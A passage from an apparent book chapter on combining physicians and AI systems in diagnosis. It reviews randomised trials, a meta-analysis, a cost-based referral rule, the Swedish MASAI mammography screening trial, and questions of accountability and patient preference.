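A physician with an AI system doesn't always do at least as well as either would alone, even though the physician can take the AI's good ideas and reject the bad ones. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found this in one of the first randomised trials of the question with a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times.

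| Who answered | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual references | 74% |
| Physicians with their usual references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two groups of physicians did not differ significantly. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it, but with so few cases the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

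The comparison was a little unfair to the physicians. The researchers had refined their GPT-4 prompt, while the physicians had no training in using the model, and 29 of the 50 used such tools less than once a month or never. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a language model writes easily and a hurried person may not. On the final diagnosis alone, access to GPT-4 again made no significant difference. Even so, the physicians with access would have scored far higher if they had simply copied GPT-4's answers.

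Later trials had better results when researchers designed how clinicians and AI would work together. In 2025 Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT that assessed each case independently, then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. The AI helped clinicians a lot, but there was no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

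The same year, Goh and colleagues published a trial of decisions doctors make once the diagnosis is fairly clear, such as whether to start a blood thinner, which involve weighing risks and a patient's circumstances. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but spent roughly two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

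Physicians who learn to follow an AI that gives good advice may also follow it when it is wrong. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's suggestions to 44 physicians who had all taken a course in using AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Despite their training, these physicians scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose suggestions were free of errors.

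The physician can also do the work and have the AI check it. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried this with OpenAI in 2025. The AI read clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only when it found what looked like a serious problem. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of records from nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards, and OpenAI was assessing its own model. Still, the study adds to the trials with written cases because it involved real patients, including many with minor illnesses.

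### When combinations gain and when they lose

Similar results appear outside medicine. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks from diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, small but statistically significant.

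The average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment typical of the losses, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%. By contrast, in an experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI.

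Combining people and AI reduced performance on average when the task was to choose between options, as in most diagnosis. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, so the evidence for a gain there is limited. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current language models. AI has since improved much faster than people have, so adding a person should now reduce accuracy on more tasks.

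Some simple algebra shows how demanding the physician's job becomes. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the physician makes the final decision. When the AI is right, the physician wrongly overrules it with probability *s*. When it is wrong, the physician finds the correct answer with probability *r*. The pair is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is better than the AI alone only if

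(1 − *a*)*r* > *as*.

In other words, the physician has to correct more of the AI's answers than they make wrong. MAI-DxO's accuracy on the hard cases, *a*, is 0.83. If the physician could solve a fifth of the cases that it got wrong, the left side would be 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034, so the physician could overrule at most 0.034/0.83, or about 4%, of its correct answers. A generalist who would diagnose only 36% of these cases correctly unaided will often disagree with a correct answer, and would have to defer to the AI nearly every time. A specialist who could solve half of the AI's failures could overrule about 10% of its correct answers and still improve the result.

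### Sending only some cases to a physician

Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, recommend giving each part of a task to whichever partner is better at it. Applied to whole cases, this means that the AI decides some of them directly and refers the rest. A hospital should refer a case when

AI's expected loss > physician's expected loss + cost of review.

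As with the refund agent, the expected loss is the chance of an error times the harm it would do, but here the person who takes over can also make mistakes.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis does harm equivalent to $20,000 and a physician's review costs $100. If the AI has a 3% chance of being wrong about a patient and the physician a 2% chance, the expected loss is $600 if the AI decides and $500 if the physician does ($400 from errors plus $100 for the review), so the hospital should refer the patient. If the physician's chance of error is 2.8%, the expected loss with referral is $660 and the AI should decide. In general, the hospital should refer a patient when the AI's chance of error exceeds the physician's by more than the cost of review divided by the harm, which here is 100/20,000, or half a percentage point. If the harm were only $2,000, the difference would have to be more than five points.

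The rule compares the AI and the physician on each case, so a physician who is worse on average can still be worth consulting. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, the AI alone would misdiagnose 100 and physicians alone would misdiagnose 150. The AI also gives a confidence score with each diagnosis, and the 200 cases with the lowest scores include 70 of its 100 errors. If physicians diagnose those 200 cases instead and get 50 wrong, the total falls to 80 errors, 30 by the AI and 50 by physicians.

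| Who decides | Wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 |
| Physicians alone | 150 |
| Physicians take 200 cases at random, AI the rest | 110 |
| Physicians take the AI's 200 least certain cases and get 50 wrong | 80 |
| Physicians take the same 200 cases and get 90 wrong | 120 |

Referral therefore works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low and physicians do better than the AI on those low-confidence cases. The situation in the last row is quite likely in practice, because cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. The hospital can check whether physicians do better by having them diagnose a sample of referred cases whose outcome later becomes clear. The physicians should see the same information as in practice, including the AI's answer if they normally see it, since a wrong suggestion may mislead them.

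The rule also helps decide whom to refer a case to. On cases like those from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the average generalist is wrong far more often than MAI-DxO, so referring these cases to a generalist would make the diagnoses worse even if the review were free. Consulting a specialist or ordering another test may be worthwhile.

Few people would consider a missed cancer and a false alarm equally harmful. The ratio of the harms assigned to these two errors determines how many patients the system refers. This ratio is hard to set because it depends on what patients and the public care about, so no experiment can supply it.

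### The MASAI trial

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that they can see. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues used an AI system to decide which scans needed the second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, the AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on high-scoring scans the AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

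| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening in the AI group required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

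Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman who has one removed is treated unnecessarily. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and such cancers are more likely to be harmless. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. These include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that developed later.

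The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the true figure could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI group would not do meaningfully worse, defined as having over 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded. It will take many more years to learn whether finding the extra cancers at screening saves lives.

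The AI was used both to reduce the number of readers, through the referral rule, and to give radiologists scores and marks that showed them where to look. The increase in cancers found must have come mainly from the scores and marks, because using fewer readers can save work but can't by itself find more cancers. The trial can't separate the two effects because no group had the marks with two readers for every scan.

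MASAI also doesn't show that an AI system could safely clear low-scoring scans alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Letting AI clear them would be the natural next step, since low-risk scans make up most of the remaining work and a radiologist who sees hundreds of normal ones in a row may lose attention, like the programmers who clicked through permission prompts. But it would need its own trial, because the cancers that the single reader caught among these scans would go unnoticed until the next screening or until the woman found a lump. The trial also used only one AI product in one country, mostly with experienced radiologists.

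Physicians may get less experience if AI takes over the routine cases. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, physicians found the type of polyp being studied in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If using AI did reduce the physicians' skill, this affects the referral rule, because a physician's expected loss rises as AI takes more of the cases they used to practise on.

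### Responsibility

Accountability for mistakes is a separate question from accuracy. When a physician misses a cancer, the patient can demand an explanation, complain to a professional body or sue. An AI system cannot be professionally disciplined, so if it acts alone, responsibility has to fall on the hospital that chose it or the company that sold it. The law could assign that responsibility, as it does for faulty pacemakers. Until it does so clearly, a physician's signature gives the patient someone to hold accountable, whether or not the law requires human oversight.

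Green's objection that oversight shifts blame onto the overseer also applies here. If the AI is usually right, a physician who wrongly overrules it will find the decision hard to defend, while one who accepts its mistake can be blamed for not checking. Holding a person responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and ability to reach a different answer. Many generalists would not have had the ability to do so for the hardest cases in Microsoft's study.

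One way around this is to make the physician responsible for what they can judge. A diagnosis usually leads to a choice that depends on what the patient values. For example, two men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer may reasonably choose differently, one preferring an operation that could leave him incontinent and the other preferring regular tests and some worry. An AI system can estimate the risks of each option, perhaps better than the physician can, but the choice can't be checked against a correct answer as a diagnosis can. A physician who discusses the choice with the patient is therefore useful even if the AI made the diagnosis alone.

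### What patients prefer

Many patients want a physician involved, and advice they don't trust may do them little good. In 2024 Reis and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people to rate written medical advice. Everyone read the same kinds of answers, labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician, and were slightly less willing to follow it. So keeping a physician only to reassure patients may not work once the hospital tells them about the AI.

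These participants judged imagined situations without information about whether the physician or the AI was more accurate. Learning that one was right twice as often in cases like theirs might change some participants' minds but not others'. A competent adult is free to choose a less accurate physician, just as they may decline a test. A screening programme, however, has to use one procedure for everybody, so it can't let each woman choose the number of readers.

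Patients who want a physician may not want the physician to overrule the AI. They may want to describe their illness to a person and hear bad news from one, and still want the most accurate diagnosis available. A clinic could offer both by having the physician talk to the patient and examine them while the AI works on the diagnosis from the same information. If the physician and the AI disagree, the physician could order a test to distinguish between the two diagnoses, or ask a specialist, and explain to the patient why another appointment is necessary.
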